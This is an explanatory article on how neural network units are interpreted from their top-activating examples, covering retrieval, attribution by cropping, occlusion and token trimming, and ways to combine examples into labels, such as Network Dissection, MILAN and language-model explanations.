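# Describing a neural network unit by the examples that activate it most

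## What does it mean to describe a unit by the examples that activate it most?

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called parameters. Training changes them in small steps, over many examples, until the network's outputs are good enough. Nobody decides what the intermediate values in the calculation should represent, so a trained image classifier contains thousands of internal quantities that vary with the picture and are identified only by an index. The most direct way to find out what one of them tracks is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, record the quantity's value for each, and look at the inputs that gave the highest values. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015) did this for an image classifier in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*. The nine training images that scored highest for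 channel 151 of the fifth convolutional layer all showed human faces, so a first guess is that the channel has something to do with faces.

The method is old for this field. *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network* (Erhan, Bengio and colleagues, 2009) briefly described it as a simple way to characterise part of a network and also listed its difficulties. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works on the inner workings of networks, calls it perhaps the simplest of the methods that rely on a dataset.

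### Units and activations

A network computes in layers, and each layer turns one list of numbers into another. In a fully connected layer, every output is a weighted sum of all the inputs plus a constant (the bias), followed by a simple nonlinear function. For example, one layer of the network in the object-detection paper *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) takes in 9,216 numbers, multiplies them by a 4,096 × 9,216 table of weights, adds the biases, and replaces every negative result with zero. Each of the 4,096 places in the resulting list is a unit, and the number in that place is the unit's activation on the given input. Erhan and colleagues instead define the activation as the weighted sum plus bias, before the nonlinear function. This difference hardly affects how inputs rank, because replacing negative sums with zero never reverses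 the order of two inputs and only creates ties at the bottom of the ranking.

A unit can be one place in a list or any other single number that the network computes. A convolutional layer applies each small set of weights at every position of the image, which produces a grid of numbers called a channel. The fifth convolutional layer that Yosinski and colleagues studied has 256 channels, each a 13 × 13 grid. *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization* (2023) defines a unit's activation as a scalar in a fully connected layer and a matrix in a convolutional one. Papers differ on what they count as a unit. Räuker and colleagues call every cell of the grid a "neuron". The object-detection paper counts 256 "functionally unique" units in a layer of 6 × 6 × 256 = 9,216 numbers, because the cells of one channel share their weights and differ only in the part of the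 image they cover.

A layer's n activations are also a point h in an n-dimensional space, the activation space. For any n coefficients v, the weighted sum v·h is a single number that varies with the input and measures how far the layer's activations extend along the direction v. A single neuron is the special case in which one coefficient is 1 and the rest are 0. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) also supply directions. An SAE is a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few active components from a large set. Each component in the set is an SAE feature. It has a direction, and its activation is how strongly it contributes to the sum for a given input.

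Language models split a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and compute a separate list of activations for each token. Much of this computation happens in feed-forward layers, which consist of two linear maps with a cut-off at zero between them. These layers hold two-thirds of the model's parameters, according to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023). A neuron in a feed-forward layer has one value per token, much as a channel has one value per image position.

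### The retrieval procedure

Finding the top-activating examples, or retrieval for short, takes five steps:

1. Choose a dataset of inputs.
2. Run each input through the trained network, with the parameters fixed, and record the unit's activation.
3. If the unit has several values per input (one for each image position or token), reduce them to one number, usually the maximum or the mean.
4. Sort the inputs by that number.
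5. Keep the first k.

The choice of reduction in step 3 can change which images rank highest. Suppose a channel has only four positions, with values 9, 0, 0, 0 on one image and 3, 3, 3, 3 on another. The first image ranks higher by the maximum (9 against 3), but the second ranks higher by the mean (3 against 2.25). The maximum favours images with one strong local match, such as a small face in a corner, while the mean favours textures that fill the frame. The object-detection paper avoids this choice by cutting images into regions beforehand. Its procedure scores about 10 million candidate regions on a single grid cell, sorts them, removes regions that overlap a higher-scoring one (otherwise the same dog would appear many times, shifted by a few pixels), and displays the top 16.

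The method needs only forward passes, the ordinary calculation from input to output. It needs no gradients (derivatives of the activation with respect to the input), and it works on any network whose internal values can be read. It also needs no labels. Yosinski and colleagues point out that ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs on which their network trained, has no category for faces. Many of the photographs contain faces, though, and that was enough for retrieval to reveal the face channel.

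The computation needed per unit depends on how many units are being described. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, list as a drawback that each neuron must be tested on a large image set. That is true for someone studying one neuron, but a single pass over the data yields the activations of every unit, and a program can keep a running list of the k inputs that activate each one most. Sorting takes little computation compared with that pass. Fully sorting n scores takes on the order of n log n operations, and Yu, Lei and colleagues (2016), in *A Greedy Approach for Budgeted Maximum Inner Product Search*, note that selecting and sorting only the B largest takes about n + B log B on average.

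The choice of dataset in step 1 deserves more thought than it usually gets. Erhan and colleagues allow inputs from either the training set, which fixed the parameters, or the test set, which the developers held back to check the result. Yosinski and colleagues later show training images, while the object-detection paper uses held-out regions. Training data is the largest collection at hand, and because the unit's weights came from it, whatever the unit tracks should occur there. But networks can fit the peculiarities of single training examples, in which case a high activation on one of them is poor evidence of how the unit responds to new inputs. Held-out data avoids this problem. If the unit tracks something common, the top examples from the two sets will probably look much alike.

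Sometimes the training set is not available, as Nguyen and colleagues mention, and sometimes it is too small to be useful. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, fitted network models to recordings from monkeys that had seen between 7,500 and 15,000 different images per session, then ranked 1.2 million ImageNet photographs by the models' predicted activations. Whatever the source, retrieval can only return examples it contains. Räuker and colleagues note that the diversity of the examples limits every dataset-based method, and Nguyen and colleagues add that the space of possible images is so vast that any collection will miss many informative ones.

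### In what sense the top examples are the nearest

We naturally think of a unit's top-activating examples as the inputs closest to what it detects. For a linear unit, this idea has an exact meaning and is true under one condition.

Let the unit have weights w, so that its activation on an input x is the inner product w·x. (A bias adds the same constant to every input and leaves the ranking alone.) The squared distance between the input and the weights is

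|x − w|² = |x|² + |w|² − 2 w·x.

The term |w|² is the same for every input. If all the inputs have the same norm, or length, then |x|² is constant too and only the last term varies, so a higher activation means a smaller distance. Sorting the inputs by activation then gives the same list as sorting them by nearness to w. Yu and colleagues describe this equivalence for recommender systems, where w represents a user and the inputs represent items, and show how it fails when lengths differ. A small example with w = (3, 4) shows both cases.

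| Input x | Norm | Activation w·x | Squared distance to w |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 18 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 20 |
| (2, 0) | 2 | 6 | 17 |

Among the three inputs of norm 1, the order by activation matches the order by distance. The input with the highest activation, (0.6, 0.8), is w scaled down to norm 1, and no other input of norm 1 activates the unit as strongly. Erhan and colleagues make the same observation about the first layer of an image network, where the bounded-norm input that maximises a unit's activation is proportional to the unit's filter (its weights laid out as a picture).

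The input (2, 0) breaks the pattern. It points the same way as (1, 0), the worst match of the three, but it is twice as long, and its activation of 6 is the highest even though (0.6, 0.8) is closer in direction to w. The inner product equals |w| |x| cos θ, where θ is the angle between input and weights, so an input can score well by matching the weights or by being large. An image's norm roughly tracks its contrast, so a high-contrast photograph that fits the filter badly can outrank a low-contrast one that fits it perfectly.

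One remedy is to equalise the norms before ranking. Karantzas and colleagues did so within the part of the image that each neuron covers, though they caution that equal norms do not fully equalise effective contrast for nonlinear cells. Yu and colleagues review a more formal method, which adds a coordinate √(M − |x|²) to each input, where M is the largest squared norm in the collection, and adds a zero to w. Every input then has the same length. In the example M is 4, the squared distances become 19, 21, 23 and 17, and (2, 0) is now the nearest input. The method is useful for fast search because it lets standard nearest-neighbour software find the highest inner products. It does little to explain what the unit detects, since the added coordinate measures only how far the input falls short of the longest one.

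Deeper units have a more serious problem, which is that there is no single w to be near. Erhan and colleagues write out the case of a unit in the second layer, with activation v·σ(Wx), where W holds the first layer's weights, v holds the unit's own weights, and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. For a linear unit the gradient with respect to the input is w, whatever the input. Here the gradient is

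v′ diag(σ(Wx) ∗ (1 − σ(Wx))) W,

where v′ is v written as a row, ∗ multiplies element by element, and diag places the results on the diagonal of a matrix. The input x appears inside the expression, so the pattern that would raise the activation fastest changes from one input to the next. If the first-layer units stay away from the flat ends of the sigmoid, the gradient points roughly along v′W, and the linear account survives as an approximation.

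The inputs that activate a unit most can be very different from each other. Suppose a network has one input number x, two first-layer units that compute max(0, x) and max(0, −x), and a second-layer unit that adds them, so its activation is |x|. Among inputs from −2 to 2, the second-layer unit activates most, and equally, on 2 and −2, which are the two inputs farthest apart.

A deep unit's weighted sum is still linear in the activations of the layer just before it. The projection of a layer's activations onto a chosen direction is also linear in those activations. If the activation vectors had equal norms, the top examples would again be the ones nearest to the unit's weights, this time in the preceding layer's activation space, but the norms generally differ. Two photographs can be close together in that space even if almost none of their pixels match.

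### From preferred stimuli to feature browsers

Neuroscientists described cells this way long before deep networks existed. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from a cell in a cat's visual cortex that had not responded to hours of light and dark spots. When they slid another glass slide into the projector, in Hubel's words, "the cell went off like a machine gun". According to *The life of the cortical column*, the moving edge of the glass had cast a thin shadow on the eye, and the cell responded only when the edge moved at close to one particular angle. Physiologists call such an input the cell's preferred stimulus, and later searches found cells that preferred faces and even particular celebrities. Erhan and colleagues compared their study of network units with this research and expected similar limitations. Retrieving the examples that most activate a unit became routine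 with the large image classifiers of the 2010s. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) used retrieval to show which training patterns activate a channel, *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (2014) selected the top K images for each unit of a network that classifies scenes, and Yosinski and colleagues released a program that displays the top nine images for any channel at a click. Work on language models followed, including a study described by Vijayakumar that retrieved the texts that most activated each of a set of feed-forward neurons and asked people to look for patterns in them. Public websites now do the same retrieval for SAE features. The best known, Neuronpedia, has written descriptions that, as far as *Circuit Insights* (2025) could establish, come from top-activating text samples with each token marked by its relative activation. Researchers have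 also applied retrieval to the visual cortex, where Karantzas and colleagues call the results "most activating images".

### The three difficulties

In 2009 researchers could already inspect a network's first layer by displaying its filters as pictures, and Erhan and colleagues wanted something comparable for the layers above. Their third section starts from the idea that the pattern to which a unit responds most could be "a good first-order representation of what a unit is doing". The simple way to find such a pattern, they write, is to look for the sample or samples in the training or test set that activate the unit most. They then raise three problems with this method and propose using optimisation to construct an input that maximises the activation instead.

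The first question is how many examples, k, to keep for each unit. The procedure doesn't specify k, and researchers have never settled on a value. Nine is common for images, the object-detection paper shows 16, and a language-model method that *Circuit Insights* uses as a baseline stores each feature's top 1,000 activations and draws 15 examples from them. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a unit may respond to several types of input and that the top nine examples may all be of one type.

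Someone then has to turn the samples into a single statement about the unit. Erhan and colleagues put "combine" in quotation marks, and would ideally like to know what the samples have in common. Sorting returns only the pictures or sentences, so someone has to work out what property they share. A decade later, Nguyen and colleagues still list this as one of the method's drawbacks.

Finally, only part of each input may have produced the high activation, and Erhan and colleagues note that it is not easy to tell which part by looking. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds strongly to a photograph of a bird on a branch. The activation is one number for the whole photograph, so we can't tell from it whether the bird or the branch produced the response.

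## Which part of each example caused the response?

If a photograph of a bird on a branch strongly activates a unit, researchers have several ways to find out whether the bird or the branch produced the response. Erhan and colleagues thought this kind of question was hard to settle by inspection. Methods that make fewer assumptions about the network also provide less information.

### Cropping and masking the image

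A convolutional channel has one activation per grid position, so the position of the highest value narrows down which pixels could have influenced it. *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?* (2014) defines a unit's receptive field as the set of input pixels that are path-connected to it, meaning that a chain of operations leads from the pixel to the unit. We can calculate this region from the size and spacing of the filters alone. Cropping the photograph to this region keeps every pixel that could have affected the activation.

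Cropping each example to the unit's receptive field often leaves too much of the image to show what caused the response. In the network from *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, a unit at the end of the convolutional layers has a receptive field of 195 × 195 pixels in a 227 × 227 input, or 74% of the image's area. A unit in a fully connected layer receives signals from every pixel, so its crop is the whole image.

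Some pixels inside the receptive field also influence the response more than others. According to *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017), influence tends towards a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, and only a fraction of the theoretical field has a real effect. Crops of the whole field therefore look more varied than the parts that drove the response. *Visual Concepts and Compositional Voting* (2017) clustered image patches by their activations, and the patches from a late layer looked loosely matched because only their central regions drove the response. Someone comparing nine crops for a deep unit should probably give the centres more weight than the edges.

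Masking the parts of an image where the activation is low adds the assumption that the important pixels lie where it is high. MILAN, the labelling system in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), keeps 15 images per neuron and marks the regions where the activation exceeds the neuron's 99th percentile. To make the mask, a program stretches the channel's grid of activations to the size of the image and hides the positions below the threshold. Network Dissection, an earlier labelling method, also makes masks this way.

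A mask shows where the unit responded, but the cause of the response can lie outside it. If we stretch a 13 × 13 grid over an image 227 pixels wide, each cell is about 17 pixels wide, but in the fifth convolutional layer each cell's value depends on a region more than 131 pixels wide. The main example in the MILAN paper is a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass without them. Its mask covers the grass, so someone who sees only the masked regions would probably write "grass" and miss the animals.

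### Projecting the activation back to pixels

Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tried to recover the pattern inside the crop. Their network contains max-pooling steps, which keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The method, deconvolution, runs the network's operations backwards:

1. Run the image through the network and record which position supplied the maximum at each pooling step.
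2. Set every activation in the chosen layer to zero except the one under study.
3. Move down a layer by putting the values back in the recorded positions, replacing negative values with zero, and applying the layer's filters in transposed form.
4. Repeat step 3 until the result is an array of pixels.

Each projection resembles a small piece of the original photograph in which the structures that contributed most to the activation stand out. Zeiler and Fergus printed these projections beside the image patches for each channel's nine highest activations. For one channel in the fifth layer, the nine patches seemed to have little in common. The projections showed grass in the background of each, which is easy to overlook when the foreground objects are all different.

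Deconvolution is nearly the same calculation as the gradient of the activation with respect to the pixels. *Striving for Simplicity* (2014) explains that the two differ only in how they treat the cut-off at zero. Suppose three cut-offs received the values 2, −1 and 3 on the way up and the signals −4, 5 and 6 on the way back down. The gradient blocks a signal where the upward value was negative, which gives −4, 0, 6. Deconvolution blocks the negative downward signals, which gives 0, 5, 6. The paper proposes a guided version that blocks a signal if either the signal or the upward value is negative, which gives 0, 0, 6.

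Under the deconvolution rule, the projection depends on the particular photograph mostly through the recorded pooling positions, because the filters are fixed and the cut-off depends only on the downward signal. In a plain network without max-pooling, two photographs that activate a channel at the same position would give the same projection, apart from its overall strength. This fits the report in *Striving for Simplicity* that deconvolution does not always work well without max-pooling layers. The guided version also uses the upward values, so its projection depends on the photograph even without max-pooling.

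### Covering up parts of the image

Crops, masks and projections estimate the important region from calculations on the intact image. Occlusion tests the region directly by covering part of the image, running the network again and measuring how far the activation falls. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across three test images and recorded the total activation of the most active channel in the fifth layer. In one image, that channel's projection showed a dog's face, and the activation dropped when the square covered the face. In another, the most active channel responded to text on a car, but the network's final classification depended more on the wheel. An occlusion map for the class label therefore can't replace one for the unit's activation.

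In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues occluded part of each top-activating image with an 11 × 11 patch of random pixels, moving the patch three pixels at a time. This produced about 5,000 altered copies of each image, and they mapped how much the unit's activation changed at each patch position. They then centred each map on the place where the unit had responded most and averaged the maps over the unit's top images to estimate its receptive field. In the first pooling layer of their scene-classifying network, the measured receptive field was about 18 pixels wide, close to the theoretical 19. In the last pooling layer it was 72 pixels wide, against a theoretical 195, so it covered about 14% of the theoretical area.

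This precision takes a lot of computation. Testing the top nine images for each of 256 channels requires about 11.5 million forward passes if the channels share no images, whereas Zhou and colleagues retrieved their top images from a collection of only 200,000. Occlusion therefore makes more sense for a few units of special interest than for cataloguing a whole network. Zimmermann and colleagues later tested people's understanding of a unit by asking them to predict how occlusion would affect it.

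### Marking and trimming text

In text, the equivalent of the mask is to colour each token by the unit's activation there. This shows where the unit fires, but the cause may be several words earlier.

In this invented example, a unit in a language model activates on the last word of "The river flooded and we walked along the muddy bank". The table gives the unit's activation at each token, then its activation at "bank" after we delete one earlier token. Importance is the share of the activation at "bank" that the deletion removes. The last column shows the activation at "bank" if the text starts at that row's token.

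| Token | Activation here | At "bank", token deleted | Importance | At "bank", text starting here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 8.0 |
| river | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.80 | 8.0 |
| flooded | 0 | 7.6 | 0.05 | 1.6 |
| and | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| we | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| walked | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| along | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| the | 0 | 8.0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| muddy | 0 | 6.8 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| bank | 8.0 | – | – | 0 |

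The unit activates on "bank" because "river" appears eight tokens earlier. "Bank" alone produces no activation. The unit's activation on "river" is only 0.5, so highlighting by activation marks "bank" and almost nothing else. A reader might then wrongly describe the unit as responding to the word "bank", or even to finance.

*N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) automated this kind of analysis. The program finds the token with the highest activation and discards the text after it, which can't affect the activation because the model processes text from left to right. It then starts from that token alone and restores earlier tokens one at a time until the activation reaches half its original value. In the example, the target is 4.0, and the activation stays between 0 and 1.6 until the program restores "river". This shows how far back the cause lies, but the trimmed text is still nine tokens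 long because it keeps everything in between, including "and we walked along the".

The program therefore also replaces each remaining token in turn with a special padding token and computes that token's importance as 1 − (masked activation / original activation). Foote and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.75 worked well, and in the example only "river" passes it. Finally, a second language model suggests plausible replacements for the important tokens. If "lake" and "stream" kept the activation high and "town" did not, we would learn something about the class of words that activates the unit.

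In real neurons, too, the token a neuron fires on can differ from the tokens that cause it to fire. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron that fires on "except" only when one of several other tokens comes before it. Another neuron depends on the phrase "category: reptiles" and on the fragment "idae", the ending of scientific names such as Gekkonidae, which can appear at varying distances before the phrase. As the researchers removed context, this neuron's activation changed abruptly at each "idae".

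The same paper measures how well the firing token predicts a neuron's firing without its context. For every neuron in a six-layer model, the researchers listed the tokens on which it had fired in ten top-activating texts, then predicted that it would fire on those tokens in ten others. In the first layer, this list predicted 89% of the firings on average, but only 45% of its predictions were correct. In the last layer, it predicted 81% of the firings, and only 20% of its predictions were correct. Adding the trimmed context raised the share of correct predictions to 67% in the first layer and 38% in the last, but lowered the share of firings predicted to 84% and 68%. Requiring an exact match on the five preceding tokens was too strict. In the first layer, 97% of the resulting predictions were correct, but they covered only 13% of the firings. Context matters at every depth, but descriptions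 of late neurons remain poor even with it. The model's designers chose an activation function meant to make neurons simpler, so neurons in ordinary models may well be harder to describe.

### When removing a part misleads

Removal tests create inputs unlike the training data. A grey square adds four sharp edges to a photograph, and a unit that detects edges may respond to them. Deleting "river" from the example sentence leaves the ungrammatical "The flooded and we walked" and moves every later word one place earlier. Replacing "river" with the padding token keeps the other words in position, but that token does not occur in ordinary prose.

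Softer replacements help somewhat. *Interpreting V1 Population Activity via Image-Neural Latent Representation Alignment* (2026) uses a patch with no hard border. At each pixel the method mixes the original value I with the local average Ī:

occluded value = (1 − αG) I + αG Ī.

The weight G is 1 at the patch's centre and falls off as a Gaussian with a standard deviation of four pixels, and α sets the overall strength. The patch still removes detail, but it fades into its surroundings.

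The choice of replacement can change the result a great deal. In *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control*, Batra, Naghashyar and colleagues (2026) studied SAE features in a model that takes both images and text, replacing the whole image while keeping the text fixed. Features related to unsafe requests lost 4.2% of their mean activation when the replacement was another image from the same set, 8.6% when it was random noise, and 21.8% when it was plain grey. For features related to spatial relations, noise had the largest effect, at 13.2%, against 8.3% for grey. Each drop therefore measures how much the image matters relative to a particular replacement. Another image may also contain some of what the feature responds to, in which case the drop would understate the original image's effect.

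A second problem arises when parts act together. Suppose a unit's activation is the smaller of two numbers, one for grass and one for an animal, both equal to 6. Covering either part brings the activation to zero, so each has an importance of 1. The two importances add up to 2, so we can't read them as shares of the response. The occlusion map does still mark the animal, which the activation mask missed.

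Suppose the activation is the larger of two numbers, one for each of two faces in a photograph, and again both equal 6. Covering either face changes nothing because the other still supplies the 6, so both get an importance of zero, even though the unit responds to nothing else in the picture. We would discover that the faces matter only by covering both at once, and the number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of parts. Foote and colleagues worked with texts of 1,024 tokens, each of which contains 523,776 pairs of tokens. Trimming handles this redundancy better because it removes many tokens together. But it would keep only the sufficient cue nearest the firing token, so the reader would never learn about the other one.

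### Does highlighting improve descriptions?

There is little direct evidence that marking the important region of each example leads to better descriptions, though it seems obvious that it should. In *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026) gave a language model up to five top-activating image-and-text samples per SAE feature, with heat maps in one version, and asked for a one-sentence description. A model then used the description to distinguish held-out samples that activate the feature from random ones. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of positive answers that were correct with the share of activating samples that were found. They report that heat maps typically raised F1 by about 0.2.

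That would be a large improvement, but the paper calls these early results and doesn't give the number of features or a table of scores. Unlike the activation masks described above, the heat maps show where the most relevant attention heads (components that move information between tokens) were directed, so they carry information from elsewhere in the model. The judging model also received heat maps, so part of the gain may come from easier judging rather than better descriptions. Batra and colleagues, a largely overlapping team, repeat the figure in the same words, so their report is not a replication. A cleaner test would show the heat maps only to the model that writes the description.

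Highlighting also helps only if the describer uses it. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* reports that MILAN sometimes fails by describing the surroundings of the highlighted region instead of the region itself.

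## How can the examples be combined into one description?

### Averaging the inputs

The most obvious way to combine the retrieved photographs is to average them pixel by pixel.

Averaging the examples works for a linear unit, whose activation is w·x, because its activation on the average of several inputs equals the average of its activations on those inputs. Averaging may fail for a nonlinear unit. Suppose a unit detects contrast by computing |x₁ − x₂|, the size of the difference between two pixels. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both give 1, the highest possible value if pixels range from 0 to 1. Their average, (0.5, 0.5), has no contrast, so it gives 0, the lowest possible value.

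If a face is on the left of one photograph and on the right of another, averaging the pixels produces two faint faces, which may not activate a face channel at all. We could instead average the activations in the layer just before the unit. The unit's weighted sum is linear in those activations, so it stays high, but there may be no photograph that produces the averaged activations. Text inputs can't be averaged the way pixels can, because there is no sentence halfway between two sentences.

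Erhan and colleagues worked out one case in which averaging is reliable. They studied a kind of network that can also generate inputs, fixed one unit at 1, and considered the average of the inputs the network then generates. If those inputs cluster tightly enough around a single pattern, their average is close to the pattern that activates the unit most. In their experiments, however, the generated samples and their averages could look like whole training examples, while the patterns that maximised the activation looked more like parts of images.

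### Counting labels that recur

If every input has labels, we can combine the examples by counting. Mondal, Garodia and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Generating Informative Textual Description for Neurons in Language Models*, did this for BERT, a language model that turns text into lists of numbers. Two other language models suggested descriptors for a collection of Amazon product reviews, such as "flavored tea" or "nice fit". The researchers merged descriptors with similar meanings into 26 groups, such as Beverage and Size/Fit, and had a model answer yes or no for each pair of review and descriptor. For each neuron, they took the 1% of reviews with the highest activations, which came to 435, and listed every descriptor that applied to them. The neuron received a descriptor c if

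f(c) > t,

where f(c) is the descriptor's share of all the entries in that list and t is a threshold.

The result is a short list of descriptors. At t = 0.35, at most two can pass, because three shares above 0.35 would add up to more than 1. The lists were also stable at this threshold. For the ten neurons tested, lists from two separate halves of the collection overlapped by 95% on average.

A descriptor can be frequent and stable without being distinctive. The table gives invented figures for one neuron. Each half of the real collection has 43,474 reviews, and I is the share of reviews that a descriptor applies to.

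| Descriptor | I in the 435 top reviews | I in all 43,474 reviews | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 80% | 78% | 1.03 |
| Beverage | 40% | 4% | 10 |

Counting alone favours Positive, which is twice as common as Beverage among the top reviews. But most reviews are positive, so knowing that a review is positive barely helps predict whether it activates the neuron. Beverage is ten times as common among the top reviews as in general. Mondal and colleagues ran into this problem and removed Positive, Product Quality and User Experience by hand, because each was associated with high activations in more than 80% of neurons. Dividing by the base rate, as in the last column, would have ranked such descriptors lower automatically.

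A high ratio is not enough to make Beverage a good description. It applies to 1,739 reviews in the whole half, but only 174 of them are among the top reviews, so nine in ten reviews about drinks do not activate the neuron strongly. The neuron may respond to something narrower, such as iced tea, or to a tone that is common in reviews of drinks. To find out, we would have to look at reviews about drinks that do not activate it.

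The paper's test doesn't include such reviews. ChatGPT labelled the top 1% of reviews for ten neurons, and the researchers took the three most common descriptors for each neuron as the reference. When the method named two descriptors per neuron, 75% of them were in the reference list, so they covered 50% of that list (an average of 1.5 out of three). Both sets of labels came from the same highly activating reviews, so a descriptor that fits every review in the collection could still count as correct.

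### Matching the unit to labelled regions

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, brings in the places where the unit is inactive. It needs images in which each region has a label, such as "sky" or "water". A program compares the mask of the unit's high activations, U, with the region that a concept covers, C, and calculates the intersection over union:

IoU = |U ∩ C| / |U ∪ C|.

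Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of pixels shared by the unit's active region and the label's region, divided by the number that at least one of them covers. The unit gets the label with the highest IoU. The method counts pixels over a set of images, but a single invented image of 4 × 4 cells can show how it works. The unit is active in the six cells in bold.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
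|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | **sky, blue** | sky, blue | sky | sky |
| Row 2 | **sky, blue** | **tree** | tree | tree |
| Row 3 | **water, blue** | **water, blue** | grass | grass |
| Row 4 | **water, blue** | water | grass | grass |

| Concept | Cells covered | Shared with the unit | Covered by either | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| water | 4 | 3 | 7 | 0.43 |
| sky | 5 | 2 | 9 | 0.22 |
| tree | 3 | 1 | 8 | 0.13 |
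| grass | 4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| sky OR water | 9 | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| water AND blue | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0.50 |
| blue | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0.71 |

IoU penalizes overly common labels. A concept that covered the whole image would include all six active cells but also ten inactive ones, so its IoU would be only 6/16, or 0.38.

The last three rows go beyond single objects. Jesse Mu and Jacob Andreas extended Network Dissection to logical combinations of concepts, a method that Mondal and colleagues summarise. OR widens a label and AND narrows it, and here both give a higher IoU than "water" alone. But "sky OR water" does well mainly because sky and water are often blue. If the vocabulary had no colours, the method would return "sky OR water", and we might conclude that the unit has two meanings when it has one that the vocabulary can't express. A higher IoU also doesn't necessarily mean that a longer formula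 describes the unit better, because allowing another operator adds candidates without removing any, so the best IoU on a given set of images can't fall.

The vocabulary also limits which relations a label can express. The neuron mentioned earlier activates on grass near animals but not on grass without them. The label "grass AND animal" matches nothing, because no pixel belongs to both a patch of grass and an animal. The label "grass" gets a positive score but leaves out the animals.

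*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* compared both kinds of label with descriptions people had written for the same neurons, using BERTScore, which measures the similarity of two texts with a language model. Across four image classifiers, Network Dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25, and the logical combinations scored between 0.01 and 0.03. The paper attributes part of the gap to the images, because Network Dissection used several models with a large vocabulary to label regions, while the code for combinations used a fixed dataset. The combinations probably also lose points for their form, since a formula full of ANDs and ORs looks very different from a sentence a person would write.

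### Generating a caption

MILAN, the system introduced in that paper, writes its own descriptions and needs no fixed vocabulary. It applies the idea of dividing by a base rate to whole phrases. Given the exemplar set E, the 15 masked images that represent a neuron, it looks for the description d with the highest pointwise mutual information:

pmi(d; E) = log p(d | E) − log p(d).

The first term is the log probability that a person who saw these image regions would describe them as d. The second is the log probability that a person would use d for any neuron. So a description scores well if it is much more probable for these images than in general.

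The researchers estimated both probabilities from human descriptions of about 20,000 units in seven networks. For each unit, three people described what the regions in its exemplar set had in common. The researchers then trained an image-captioning model, adapted to take several masked images as input at once, to estimate p(d | E) from these data, and a smaller language model to estimate p(d) from the descriptions alone.

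In practice, the full formula produces awkward phrases. It penalises common words, including ones that grammar requires, such as "the". The researchers therefore weakened the second term by a factor λ:

wpmi(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

The captioning model first generates 50 probable descriptions, and the weighted formula, with λ set to 0.2, is then used to pick one. The table gives invented probabilities for three descriptions of the grass neuron, and the scores calculated from them using natural logarithms.

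| Description | p(d given E) | p(d) | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 0.2 | Score at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| objects | 0.12 | 0.10 | **−2.12** | −1.66 | 0.18 |
| grass | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | **−1.52** | 1.61 |
| grass near animals | 0.02 | 0.0005 | −3.91 | −2.39 | **3.69** |

At λ = 0, the formula is an ordinary captioner and selects the vaguest description, while the full correction selects the most specific one. At λ = 0.2, it selects "grass", which is better than "objects" but still omits the animals. It would select "grass near animals" at this setting only if the captioning model assigned that phrase a considerably higher probability.

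On four networks held out of the training data, MILAN's descriptions had BERTScores of 0.31 to 0.38 against human descriptions. Captioning without the correction scored 0.27 to 0.34, and the correction raised the score on every network, by 0.01 to 0.08. MILAN could also describe things for which the earlier methods had no label, such as splashes of water. When the images contained something unfamiliar, its descriptions were sometimes wrong (it labeled brass instruments as noodle dishes) or vague ("similar color patterns"). For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, its description included only the dogs.

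The base rate in MILAN's formula is how often a description occurs among neurons. Images that do not activate the neuron do not affect the choice of description. They do not affect the evaluation either, because the people who wrote the reference descriptions saw only the exemplar set. If all 15 images contain grass but the neuron responds to a texture that grass shares with carpet, MILAN and the human describers could agree on "grass" and both be wrong.

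### Asking a language model to read the examples

A general-purpose language model can describe a unit without any training on human descriptions of units. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) introduced this approach in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, using GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. GPT-4 receives sequences of tokens with the neuron's activations and writes a short explanation of what the neuron fires on (summarised in Atkinson and Feucht, 2024, *Automated Interpretability*).

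The first results were poor. The OpenAI team released descriptions of all 307,200 neurons and reported that just over 1,000 of them, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested whether a neuron activates on every text that fits its description and on no others, and found high error rates even among the descriptions in which GPT-4 had the most confidence.

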